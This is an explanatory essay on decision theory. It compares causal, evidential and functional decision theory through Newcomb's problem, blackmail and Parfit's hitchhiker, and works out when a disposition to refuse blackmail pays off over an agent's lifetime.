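# Comparing functional and causal decision theory when an agent's decision rule affects which problems it faces

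## The two theories and two ways of scoring them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when it is unsure what each option will lead to. Its two long-standing theories, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), recommend different choices in problems where someone predicts the agent's choice and acts on the prediction before the agent chooses. In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT), and argued that agents who follow it end up better off in such problems than those who follow CDT or EDT. Whether they do depends a good deal on the point from which one starts counting an agent's gains and losses.

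Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) shows why with a case of blackmail. Donald has committed an indiscretion, and Stormy has found out. If she demands hush money, he can refuse and expose her as a blackmailer, but that would also make his indiscretion public and hurt them both. Paying would hurt him less, so he pays. Stormy can predict this, so she has reason to blackmail him. If Donald were the sort of man who would expose her however much it hurt him, and Stormy knew it, she would probably leave him alone.

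Schwarz adds two stipulations in a stricter version of the case. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting how her victim will react, so even someone who would firmly refuse may receive a demand. The victim is also certain never to be in a similar position again, which removes the usual reason to refuse, namely to deter future blackmailers. The only remaining argument for refusing is that people who would refuse seldom receive the demand.

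According to Schwarz, decision theorists commonly take the story to show that an agent would be better off irrational in some situations. Yudkowsky and Soares argue instead that if refusers do better, then refusing was the rational choice, and a theory that has Donald pay is mistaken.

### What the theories have in common and where they part

Utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. Decision theorists often write it in dollars, assuming that a gain of $1,000,000 counts for exactly as much as a thousand gains of $1,000. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A decision rule is a general procedure for choosing an act in a decision problem, and CDT, EDT and FDT are all decision rules. A disposition is what an agent would do in a given problem, whether or not the problem ever arises. For example,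 Donald could be disposed to refuse blackmail even if nobody ever blackmails him. A predictor is someone who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. Stormy is a predictor, and so is anyone who decides how to treat a person based on what they expect that person to do.

All three theories direct the agent to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the shared formula as

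EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o; x) · U(o)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, x is whatever the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ o; x) is the probability of o in the hypothetical scenario where the agent does a. The whole quarrel is about how to build that scenario.

Under EDT the agent simply conditions on having chosen the act, and so maximises E[U | Act = a, Obs = x].

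Under CDT the agent asks what the act would bring about. Yudkowsky and Soares use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's way of making this exact. Besides probabilities P, the agent has a graph G that shows which variables cause which. The operation do(Act = a) sets the act to a, recomputes everything causally downstream of it, and leaves the rest of the world as it was. The agent then maximises

E[U | do(Act = a), Obs = x].

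Today's act has no causal effect on a forecast made yesterday, so the agent holds the forecast fixed while comparing the options. CDT has other formulations, and not every causal decision theorist would accept the graphs, but any version that treats the forecast as causally independent of the act gives the same answers in the problems below.

FDT keeps Pearl's operation and applies it somewhere else. An FDT agent regards its choice as the output of a mathematical function, one that takes beliefs, goals and observations as input and returns an act. It asks which output of that function would be best, and maximises

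E[U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, summarize the change as "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." This matters in practice because a function can have more than one instance. If a predictor forecasts the agent by running an accurate model of how the agent decides, the predictor computes the same function, so when the agent supposes a different output, it must also suppose a different forecast.

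Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation involved subjunctive dependence, which holds when two things depend on the output of the same function, even if neither causes the other. In their example, two calculators on opposite sides of the globe both compute 6288 + 1048 and display 7336. Neither display causes the other, but anyone who imagines the sum coming out differently should imagine both displays changing. Ordinary causation is a special case of subjunctive dependence, since what a scribe writes when copying one of the displays also depends on the sum. A coincidence does not count as subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, replacing one with a green calculator would not change the color of the other.

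The restriction to shared functions distinguishes FDT from EDT. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion both gives people a taste for smoking and causes cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A standard EDT agent refrains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, because smoking does not affect the lesion and the lesion does not compute anyone's decision function.

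A function that returns "refuse" on a given input does so as a matter of logic, so imagining that it returns "pay" requires a counterpossible, which is a supposition that something logically or mathematically impossible is true. Nobody has a satisfactory general theory of counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, and they take the graph of dependencies as given in their worked problems.

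The two formulas also treat observations differently. A CDT agent conditions on what it has seen, which rules out scenarios that conflict with the observation. An FDT agent uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, such as the one for input x rather than input y, and it still considers the scenarios in which it would have seen something else. FDT shares this feature with updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent considers policies, each of which assigns an act to everything the agent might observe, and follows the one with the highest expected utility under the probabilities it held before any observation in the problem. Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalisation of UDT. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that selects whole policies, though as far as they can tell the choice between versions matters only in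 problems with several agents.

### Newcomb's problem, with the box closed and open

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B. She set up the boxes and left before the agent's choice.

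A CDT agent reasons that nothing it does now can change p, the probability that box B is full. Taking only box B is worth p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 for every value of p, so the agent doesn't need to know p.

An FDT agent assumes the predictor uses a model of its decision function, so the prediction varies with the output the agent supposes. If the function returns "one box", box B is full with probability 0.99, and the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it returns "two boxes", box B is full with probability 0.01, and the expected utility is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The FDT agent therefore takes one box. An EDT agent gets the same figures by conditioning on its choice, and also takes one box.

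The usual defence of two-boxing grants that two-boxers end up poorer, but blames the predictor for rewarding irrational people. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and thinks this is because philosophers have seldom asked how the predictor makes the predictions. A predictor who uses statistical patterns among people could be accurate enough for EDT and CDT to conflict, and Neal would take both boxes in that case. But Neal argues that near-perfect accuracy would require simulating the participant's thoughts. A participant who cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation then has a causal reason to take one box, because if she is the simulation, her choice determines what the predictor puts in that box. On this view, even CDT recommends taking one box when the predictor is accurate enough.

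That escape does not obviously work in Gary Drescher's variant, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing two full boxes. Suppose the agent sees two full boxes. A CDT agent conditions on what it sees and compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking only box B, so it takes both. An EDT agent also takes both, because it already knows that box B is full.

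An FDT agent takes only box B, even though it can see the $1,000 in the other box. It is choosing what its function returns on the input "two full boxes", and the predictor predicted that same output before deciding what to put in box B. If the output is "one box", the agent has a 99% chance of getting $1,000,000. In the other 1% of cases, the agent sees that box B is empty, which is a different input, and takes both boxes for $1,000. Its average payoff is $990,010. If the output is "two boxes", the agent has a 1% chance of $1,001,000 and a 99% chance of $1,000, or $11,000 on average.

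| Act on seeing two full boxes | Gets if box B is full | Gets if box B is empty | Average before the predictor acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both (CDT, EDT) | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| Take box B only (FDT) | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |

The wording of the problem matters a little here. In Schwarz's version, a demon fills the box if she predicts that the participant will take just one box, and he doesn't mention what the participant sees. He counts CDT agents as $1,000 ahead whether the box is full or empty. In Drescher's version, the FDT agent gives up the $1,000 only when it sees that the box is full.

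Blackmail has the same structure, except that the agent observes a demand instead of the boxes. A CDT agent conditions on having received the demand, compares the hush money with ruin, and pays. An FDT agent asks what its decision function should return on the input "demand". If the output is "refuse", the blackmailer has probably foreseen it and sent no demand, so refusing looks better if her predictions are accurate enough for the stakes. Schwarz finds this a strange way to assess an act, because most of the value of refusing comes from scenarios in which the agent never receives a demand.

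### Scoring the decision or scoring the rule

Schwarz wrote all this as a referee for a philosophy journal to which Yudkowsky and Soares had submitted their paper. After one round of revisions, he recommended letting them resubmit it with major changes, but the editors rejected it. By his account, the main reason was a presentation "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". According to MIRI's *New paper* announcement, the FDT paper was drafted first, and a companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, grew out of material cut from it. The Journal of Philosophy published the companion paper (Levinstein and Soares 2020), so FDT does appear in the academic literature, though not in its fullest statement.

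One of Schwarz's complaints was that the paper constantly describes FDT agents as outperforming others, when it is far from obvious that they do. It depends on how one measures. Put Donald in front of Stormy's demand and compare what he loses under each theory. The CDT agent loses the hush money and the FDT agent loses much more, so at that point, Schwarz says, the CDT agent fares dramatically better. Yet people known to follow FDT are less likely to face the demand at all. Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to take this into account, at least where it is a consequence of the agent's own dispositions. To do so, he observes, is in effect to ask which decision rule an engineer should choose in order to build an agent that gets the most utility over its lifetime. (He does not concede that the answer must be FDT.)

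The per-decision score is how well an agent does in a decision problem, given that it faces that problem. The lifetime score is the expected utility of having a decision rule, counting the rule's effect on which problems arise. In the table above, the columns for a full and an empty box B give per-decision scores, and there the agent who takes both boxes is never behind and is sometimes $1,000 ahead. The last column gives the lifetime score for a life consisting of a single encounter with the predictor, and there the same agent is $979,010 behind.

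Defenders of either theory can accept all of these figures. They disagree about which score bears on the rationality of a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares measure a theory by the average utility its followers can expect if they face a dilemma repeatedly, where the dilemma begins before the predictor has made up her mind. Schwarz replied to a commenter in January 2019 that a somewhat more adequate test is which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better than selfish FDT agents. He added that he could not prove his test was the more adequate one. He also allows that in a world like ours purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime with FDT, but he still thinks its advice to someone who has received a blackmail demand is insane. These views are consistent because the lifetime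 score applies to a rule and the per-decision score to an act, and it takes a further argument to show that every act a good rule produces is rational.

Doing well in one kind of problem also does not establish a good lifetime score. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the wealth of EDT agents in Newcomb's problem does not vindicate EDT, because their success does not generalise.

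*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) gives the lifetime question a more precise, formal treatment. Sjölander complains that authors, including Levinstein and Soares, often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining performance. Sjölander points out that the expected utility of an act ranks acts, so comparing theories requires a different measure. The paper proposes the expected utility that would result if a policy-maker could make everyone follow a given decision theory, for instance through education. The policy-maker is like Schwarz's engineer, but chooses a theory for a population instead of a single machine.

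In Newcomb's problem, the measure depends on a quantity Sjölander calls Δ. It is the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the probability that she forecasts it if everyone follows EDT. CDT scores higher when Δ is smaller than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 with the usual sums. If the predictor stays 99% accurate whichever theory people adopt, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and EDT, which recommends one-boxing, scores $979,000 higher. This is also the gap between the FDT agent's $990,000 and the two-boxer's $11,000. If she instead predicts from age, sex and education, which happen to correlate with how people currently choose, changing everyone's theory would not change her forecasts. Δ is then zero, and CDT scores $1,000 higher.

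Sjölander compares CDT with EDT, but the comparison extends to any theory that has everyone take one box, assuming the predictor responds in the same way to theories that dictate the same act. An FDT agent who knew that the forecast was based on age and schooling would presumably take both boxes anyway, since such a forecast doesn't involve computing a decision function. A predictor of either kind could have the same 99% record, which measures how well her forecasts have matched people's choices so far. But the lifetime score depends on whether her forecasts would change if the decision rule did.

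## How an engineer would calculate the value of a decision rule

An engineer choosing a decision rule for a machine needs two estimates for each problem the machine might meet: how likely a machine with that rule is to meet the problem at all, and how well it would do there. The lifetime score of a rule r multiplies the two estimates and adds up the results:

V(r) = Σ P(i | r) · u(i, r)

The sum is over the problems i, P(i | r) is the probability that an agent with rule r meets problem i, and u(i, r) is the expected utility the agent gets in that problem. If the agent could meet the same problem several times, the expected number of times it does so replaces the probability.

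The per-decision score holds P(i | r) fixed and compares only u(i, r). To see how far the two scores can come apart, take the lifetime scores of two rules, r and s, subtract one from the other and regroup:

V(r) − V(s) = Σ P(i | r) · [u(i, r) − u(i, s)] + Σ [P(i | r) − P(i | s)] · u(i, s)

The sum on the left compares how well the two rules do in the problems that an agent with rule r faces. The sum on the right is the effect of facing different problems. It is zero if the choice of rule doesn't affect which problems the agent faces, and then a rule that does best in every decision also has the best lifetime score.

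### The break-even point in blackmail

Let d be the price the blackmailer demands and D the damage if the agent refuses, with D larger than d. The threat rate is the probability that an agent with a given disposition receives a demand. Call it q_P for payers and q_R for refusers. An agent who receives no demand loses nothing, so payers lose q_P · d on average and refusers lose q_R · D. Refusing is the better rule when

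q_R · D < q_P · d

If the loss from exposure is nine times the hush money, for example, refusing is better only if refusers receive fewer than a ninth as many demands as payers. In the regrouped formula, q_R · (D − d) is the refuser's average extra loss, because a refuser loses D − d more than a payer whenever a demand arrives. The term (q_P − q_R) · d is the average saving from the demands that refusing prevents.

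*Performative Prediction* (2020) studies a close parallel in machine learning, predictive models that change the data they are meant to predict. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected loss when each model is judged on the data that its own use produces. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower expected loss on the data that its use produces, so that retraining on that data would return the same model. A model can have either property without the other, though they coincide if the model changes nothing. Paying blackmail is stable, since it is the cheapest response to the demands that payers receive. Refusing can be optimal without being stable. A refuser would save money by paying the few demands that arrive if their number stayed the same, but paying would attract more.

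To put numbers on the threat rates, suppose the blackmailer predicts payers and refusers equally well, with accuracy a, and sends a demand only if she predicts payment. Payers then receive a demand with probability a and refusers with probability 1 − a, and refusing wins when

a > D / (D + d)

Suppose a blackmailed agent loses 1 by paying and 9 by refusing, and the blackmailer predicts correctly with probability *a*. On average, payers lose *a* and refusers lose 9(1 − *a*), which are equal at *a* = 0.9. Payers lose 0.95 and refusers 0.45 if the blackmailer is right 95% of the time, compared with 0.8 and 1.8 if the blackmailer is right 80% of the time.

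Yudkowsky and Soares work through a version with higher stakes, which they call Mechanical Blackmail. The blackmailer has written a program that will publish information damaging to both parties, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she always recognises payers but mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time. Refusers then lose $900 on average and payers $1,000, so an FDT agent refuses, even with the letter in hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake. At an error rate of 0.11% the refuser's average loss would be $1,100, and the FDT agent would pay. (The paper prints 0.011%, apparently a slip, because at that rate refusing would cost only $110 on average.)

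Schwarz chose a much more lopsided example, in which a blackmailer demands $1 from someone whom exposure would ruin. He gave the ruin no dollar value. If it is worth $100,000, refusing is the better rule only when the blackmailer's accuracy exceeds about 0.99999, or roughly one error in 100,000 predictions. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9% of the time, which is extremely reliable by most standards, a refuser loses $100 on average and a payer loses a little under $1. Defenders of FDT sometimes make the case easier for themselves by assuming almost perfect prediction. *The omnizoid Heighn FDT debate 1*, for instance, sets $1 against $1,000,000 with one error in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). Refusing then wins by an enormous factor, but only because the assumed error rate is so small.

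One-boxing in Newcomb's problem requires a much less accurate predictor than refusing to pay in Mechanical Blackmail. With the usual $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the better lifetime score once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%, whereas refusing requires about 99.9% with the same two sums. The thresholds differ because a one-boxer gives up $1,000 for a better chance of $1,000,000, while a refuser who receives a demand loses $999,000 more than by paying, in return for a better chance of keeping $1,000.

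*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested the Newcomb calculation on learning agents designed to guard against the worst case among the hypotheses they consider. The predictor read the agent's policy, and its accuracy ranged from 0.5 (guessing) to 1. With the experiment's payoffs, one-boxing was the better policy above an accuracy of 0.55, which implies that the small prize was one tenth the size of the large one. The agents consistently chose the better policy on both sides of that threshold. But they had full information about the rewards, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent could work out for itself how well someone predicts it.

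### Blackmailers who threaten everyone

Some blackmailers send the same demand to everyone, without predicting who will pay, and hope that enough people do. Let f be the share of blackmailers who do this, and suppose that the rest predict perfectly. A payer who has something to hide then always receives a demand, and a refuser receives one with probability f. Refusing is better only if f · D < d, or f < d/D.

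| Price and damage | Accuracy needed if every blackmailer predicts | Highest tolerable share of indiscriminate blackmailers if the rest predict perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 90% | 11.1% |
| $1,000 and $1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| $1 and $100,000 | 99.999% | 0.001% |

The two kinds of failure add up, so a rule can pass each test separately and still lose. Suppose the stakes are again 1 and 9, 10% of blackmailers threaten everyone, and the others are 95% accurate. Refusers receive a demand from all of the indiscriminate blackmailers and 5% of the others, or 14.5% in total, and lose 1.305 on average. Payers receive a demand 95.5% of the time and lose 0.955 on average. Payers do better here, even though 10% is below the limit of 11.1% and 95% is above the required 90%.

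An agent that could recognise an indiscriminate demand would do better with a more discriminating policy. Refusing does nothing to reduce the number of form letters, so it should pay those and refuse the blackmailers who choose their victims by prediction. (Blackmailers would then have a reason to write what looks like a form letter.)

These figures also settle an argument in the comments on Schwarz's post. In October 2022 a reader named James disputed Schwarz's claim that an FDT agent would not pay the $1. James wrote that if there is some probability that the blackmailer threatened the agent unconditionally, an FDT agent would pay a small enough demand, and how small can be calculated from the theory. Schwarz agreed that this depends on how fallible the blackmailer is, but replied that an FDT agent would still refuse to pay even $1 to some possible blackmailer who is highly but not perfectly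 reliable.

Schwarz and James are both right. Suppose that 1% of blackmailers threaten everyone, the rest predict perfectly by modelling the agent's decision function, and exposure costs $100,000. An FDT agent then pays any demand below $1,000 and refuses anything above it. It refuses a demand for $1 only if the share of indiscriminate blackmailers is below one in 100,000. FDT therefore does not always refuse blackmail, and Schwarz's objection applies only when "extremely reliable" means close to infallible. But he did stipulate extreme reliability, and such a case is certainly possible, so James's correction limits the objection to fewer cases but does not remove it.

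### Reputation, detected dispositions and silent predictions

Refusing can lower the threat rate in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The most familiar is reputation. If Donald refuses publicly, future blackmailers hear of it and leave him alone. CDT already counts this effect, because the act of refusing causes it. Suppose paying now would lead to n further demands at the same price, all of which he would pay, and refusing now would prevent them. Donald loses (n + 1) · d in total if he pays and D if he refuses, so a CDT agent refuses when n is greater than D/d − 1. With d = 1 and D = 9, it refuses if doing so would prevent more than eight later demands. Schwarz stipulates that the victim will never be in a similar position again, so in his case n is zero.

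A disposition to refuse blackmail can deter it even if the agent has never refused before, as long as others can detect the disposition. Stormy may notice that Donald is proud and vindictive, or read a machine's source code, and decide not to attempt blackmail. Once a demand arrives, the victim can no longer change what Stormy detected, so a CDT agent ignores this effect when deciding whether to pay. The engineer does consider it, because she chooses the disposition that others will detect. She can also make the disposition easier to detect, for example by publishing the code.

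A blackmailer may also make her prediction in private. She studies Donald, concludes that he would refuse, and drops the idea. He never learns that she considered it, and nobody else can learn from it. Such a prediction affects the lifetime score in the same way as a detected disposition, by lowering q_R, but its effect is much harder to measure. A refuser who has gone twenty years without a demand cannot tell whether blackmailers foresaw his refusal or had nothing to use against him. To measure the effect, the engineer would have to compare the threat rates of many payers and many refusers who were otherwise alike.

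Without any detection or prediction, payers and refusers receive the same number of demands, and refusing just loses D − d each time. Economists who study the evolution of preferences have found similar results. According to *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023), Robert Frank showed in 1987 that commitment succeeds in evolution when individuals can commit themselves and identify others who have. In a 1998 model by Güth and Kliemt, people who cooperate only with other cooperators die out if nobody can observe anyone's type, because they cannot tell whom to cooperate with.

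### Partial detection

Most real cases lie somewhere between full detection and none. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018), each player observes the other players' types with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each type is. In the blackmail case, the blackmailer recognises a refuser with probability p, and leaves him alone when she does. The value of refusing then depends heavily on how she treats people whose type she can't observe.

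If she threatens strangers, payers always receive a demand and refusers receive one with probability 1 − p. A blackmailer who threatens a victim she cannot read is in effect indiscriminate, so the earlier condition applies with 1 − p in place of f. With costs of 1 and 9, she must recognise refusers at least eight times out of nine for refusing to be no worse than paying. If she leaves strangers alone, only payers she recognises receive demands, so refusing is the better rule for any p above zero.

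If a blackmailer can't tell which strangers would refuse to pay, whether she threatens them depends on how many would refuse. In Mechanical Blackmail, she gains $1,000 if her target pays and loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses, so if she goes by expected value, she will stop once refusers make up about 0.1% of the population. Payers then benefit too, because she leaves everyone alone. The value of a rule to one agent can therefore depend on what rules other agents have.

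A single machine could get the same effect by refusing at random. Suppose it refuses 0.2% of demands, and the blackmailer knows this rate but cannot predict which demands it will refuse. The blackmailer would then lose about $1,000 on average by making a demand. If an indiscriminate blackmailer threatened the machine, the machine would lose about $3,000 on average, while one that always refuses would lose $1,000,000. The randomizing machine would do better than one that always pays as long as fewer than about a third of blackmailers were indiscriminate. The engineer therefore has an alternative to always refusing or always paying, but it requires a blackmailer who can tell a refusal rate of 0.2% from zero.

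The extra margin above 0.1% matters. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) studies games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing a limited number of samples of that strategy. In most such games where the players' interests are not directly opposed, the commitment that would be ideal under perfect observation loses its advantage if there is any uncertainty about what the follower sees. The leader can fix this by moving the commitment slightly away from the ideal, so that a follower who misjudges it slightly still responds as the leader wants. When the follower sees more samples, the leader can come close to the ideal payoff.

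The value of partial detection varies greatly between games. In the simulations of *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016), where an opponent can distinguish some courses of action but not others, a little observability gave most of the value of full observability. The paper also proves that a small loss of observability can greatly reduce that value, both when nearly everything is observable and when almost nothing is. Firm refusal at extreme stakes looks more like these cases than the simulated average, since even 99.9% detection is not enough when the stakes are $1 against $100,000 and the blackmailer threatens strangers.

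### Faking

If blackmailers avoid people who look as though they would refuse, the best disposition may be to look that way but pay if blackmailed. Friedman and Singh (2003) call this the mimicry problem in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*. A taste for vengeance deters others, but acting on it reduces the avenger's own fitness, so one has to explain why evolution doesn't favour imitators who appear vengeful but never take revenge.

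With a blackmailer who is 95% accurate, and losses of 1 for paying and 9 for refusing a demand, a payer loses 0.95 on average and a real refuser loses 0.45. An imitator whom the blackmailer cannot tell from a refuser receives a demand 5% of the time and pays it, so he loses only 0.05 on average. If she detects the imitation with probability s and then treats him like any other payer, he receives a demand with probability 0.05 + 0.9s. He then does worse than a real refuser only when s is above about 0.44. This threshold is lower if keeping up the imitation adds to his losses. Real refusal is therefore worth building only if the blackmailer is good at detecting imitators as well as open payers.

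Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences. Greater cognitive sophistication is costly, but it gives an individual some chance of reading a less sophisticated opponent perfectly and misleading him about what it will do. They define the effective cost of deception as the lowest available ratio of the cost of extra sophistication to the probability that it fools the least sophisticated opponent. If extra sophistication costs 0.1 and works half the time, the ratio is 0.2. For a broad class of games, they prove that an outcome with the highest total payoff is stable if and only if a player's gain from deviating alone is smaller than this effective cost. Their games are symmetric and blackmail is not, so the result doesn't transfer directly, but it suggests that real refusers survive only where imitating them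 is costly or unreliable.

Imitators need not eliminate the agents they imitate. In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) found two long-run outcomes in a model where people observe one another's vengefulness imperfectly and sometimes act in error. In one, only the non-vengeful survive and nobody gains from cooperation; in the other, both types survive and share the gains. An engineer who relied on this model would need to know which outcome held in the population her machine was entering.

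Faking is easiest when the blackmailer relies on signs that the victim controls, such as a reputation for temper. A follower who observes samples of a leader's actual play is harder to fool, and *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* finds that leaders in that setting gain very little by misrepresenting their commitments. A blackmailer who can run the victim's program is even harder to fool, because a program that pays when threatened will also pay when tested, unless it can recognise the test.

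### Why an engineer who uses CDT accepts the calculation

None of this arithmetic requires the engineer to believe in FDT. Suppose she follows CDT. Her act is to install a rule, and she compares the options by

E[U | do(Rule = r)]

The rule the engineer installs determines how the machine would respond to a demand. A blackmailer who studies the machine bases a forecast on that response, and the forecast determines whether the blackmailer makes the demand. Each step is ordinary causation. Unlike an agent that has already received a demand, the engineer acts before anyone has made a forecast. If her estimates of P(i | r) describe what installing each rule would cause, a rule's lifetime score is the causal expected utility of installing it.

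The same calculation gives the price that a CDT agent would pay to bind itself, that is, to fix a future refusal in advance so that it makes no decision when the time comes. The price is at most q_P · d − q_R · D. In Mechanical Blackmail it comes to $1,000 against a perfect predictor and $100 against one who mistakes refusers for payers 0.09% of the time. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) has a version in which the blackmailer predicts the agent from its stolen source code. CDT tells the agent to pay for the chance to bind itself to refuse if the theft is still to come. Once the blackmailer has copied the code and made her forecast, a new rule can no longer prevent the demand, and a CDT engineer would leave the machine disposed to pay. (A CDT agent able to rewrite itself would draw the same line between forecasts already made and forecasts still to come.)

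Critics of FDT accept this part too. *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* grants that someone facing a highly reliable blackmailer does better if disposed to refuse, and denies only that refusing is rational once the demand has arrived. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, which is friendlier to FDT, also treats it as agreed that, before the blackmailer makes her prediction, one should commit to refusing.

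The engineer's calculation ranks dispositions, and different mechanisms can produce the same disposition. A comment in *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* lists a physical device that prevents the agent from giving in, a belief that the gods will send those who give in to hell, hypnosis, and wholehearted adoption of FDT. If each makes refusal equally certain and equally easy to predict, q_R is the same for all four, and the engineer can choose between them based on cost and what else they would make the agent do.

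## The case for acting on the rule that does best over a lifetime

Defenders of FDT hold that the rule with the best lifetime score is rational to follow at every decision, even one that arises only because a blackmailer misjudged her victim. They therefore disagree with an engineer who builds a machine to refuse blackmail but thinks each refusal is a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares defend refusing after such a misjudgment in Mechanical Blackmail, on the ground that it is advantageous to be "the kind of agent that makes such decisions".

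A commenter on MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) restates the view in terms that a causal decision theorist can follow, saying that the right act in a problem is the one an agent would choose if you had built that agent as CDT recommends. CDT already implies which disposition the builder should install, but the further claim that an act is right because a well-chosen disposition produces it needs an argument.

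### Parfit's hitchhiker

That claim looks most natural in a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city, on condition that the agent withdraws $1,000 on arrival and gives it to her. She can't enforce this, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. If she drives off alone, the agent loses the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once the agent has reached the city, should it pay?

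Once in the city, a CDT agent sees nothing more to gain by paying. An EDT agent also refuses, since learning that it was $1,000 poorer would be bad news. Both can predict this in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver nearly always leaves them there. An FDT agent pays because it is choosing what its decision function returns on the input "safe in the city", and the driver was judging that same output when she decided whether to give it a ride.

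If the driver judges honest and dishonest promises equally well, the losses are as follows.

| Disposition | Loss once in the city | Loss if the driver leaves | Average loss, counted from the desert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay (FDT) | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Don't pay (CDT, EDT) | $0 | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |

The gap between the averages is $979,010, the same as in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems are equivalent, with the rescue replacing the million and the fare replacing the $1,000 in box A. Yet many people would pay the driver and also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this may be because the money left behind is vivid in one story and death is vivid in the other, or because failing to pay the driver seems like betraying a rescuer. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little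 trust.

That conclusion also weakens the hitchhiker case as evidence for FDT. A person who values gratitude or keeping promises at more than $1,000 has a reason to pay that CDT recognises. The case tests the theories only if the hitchhiker cares about nothing except survival and money, and it is less obvious that this person should pay.

Following the better rule also costs the hitchhiker much less than it costs the blackmail victim. When the decision comes, someone disposed to pay the driver gives up only $1,000, whereas someone disposed to refuse in Mechanical Blackmail loses an extra $999,000. A person could easily accept the first loss but not the second because of its size. But anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because paying is the better rule needs a reason other than the size of the loss to reject refusing the blackmailer.

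### The argument from utility

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for FDT mainly by comparing how well agents do under each theory. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, agents who follow CDT or EDT nearly always find box B empty, while those who follow FDT nearly always find it full. If a decision theory is meant to help agents get what they want, FDT does this better.

They say that supporters of all three theories can agree it would be great news that a beloved daughter had adopted FDT, because she would then get more of what she wants out of life. It would be strange if the correct theory of rationality were one that loving parents had to keep from their children.

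MacAskill replies that what a parent should hope for depends on the world. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, almost any other theory would be preferable. And if a long-dead predictor had filled the boxes, and MacAskill knew what was in them while his daughter did not, he would hope that she followed CDT. Taking both boxes would get her another $1,000 whatever they contained. The daughter argument therefore favours FDT only if the parent is thinking about predictors still to come, and so wants a child who would take one box.

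Another possible reply is that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that one can devise a problem that rewards any rule, however silly. A rule of choosing the option that comes first in the alphabet does well if a predictor pays its followers and punishes everyone else. But we already know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad. Whether FDT is rational in general is still in dispute, so the reply assumes what it needs to prove. They add that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the act she expects, whatever the reasoning behind it, which is roughly what they mean by a fair problem.

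Defenders of two-boxing can also appeal to dominance, since taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this argument holds the contents fixed while varying the act, which is how CDT compares options. If one instead holds fixed the dependence between the prediction and the decision function, switching to two boxes makes the agent poorer. They argue that each theory has its own notion of dominance, so none of these notions is a neutral standard for choosing between the theories.

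MacAskill makes the same complaint about utility. A causal decision theorist also claims that two-boxing has the higher expected utility, so saying that FDT gets more utility begs the question unless both sides first agree on a way to measure it that doesn't assume either theory is right.

### Acting as one would have committed

Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments that CDT or EDT falls short even by standards its own followers accept.

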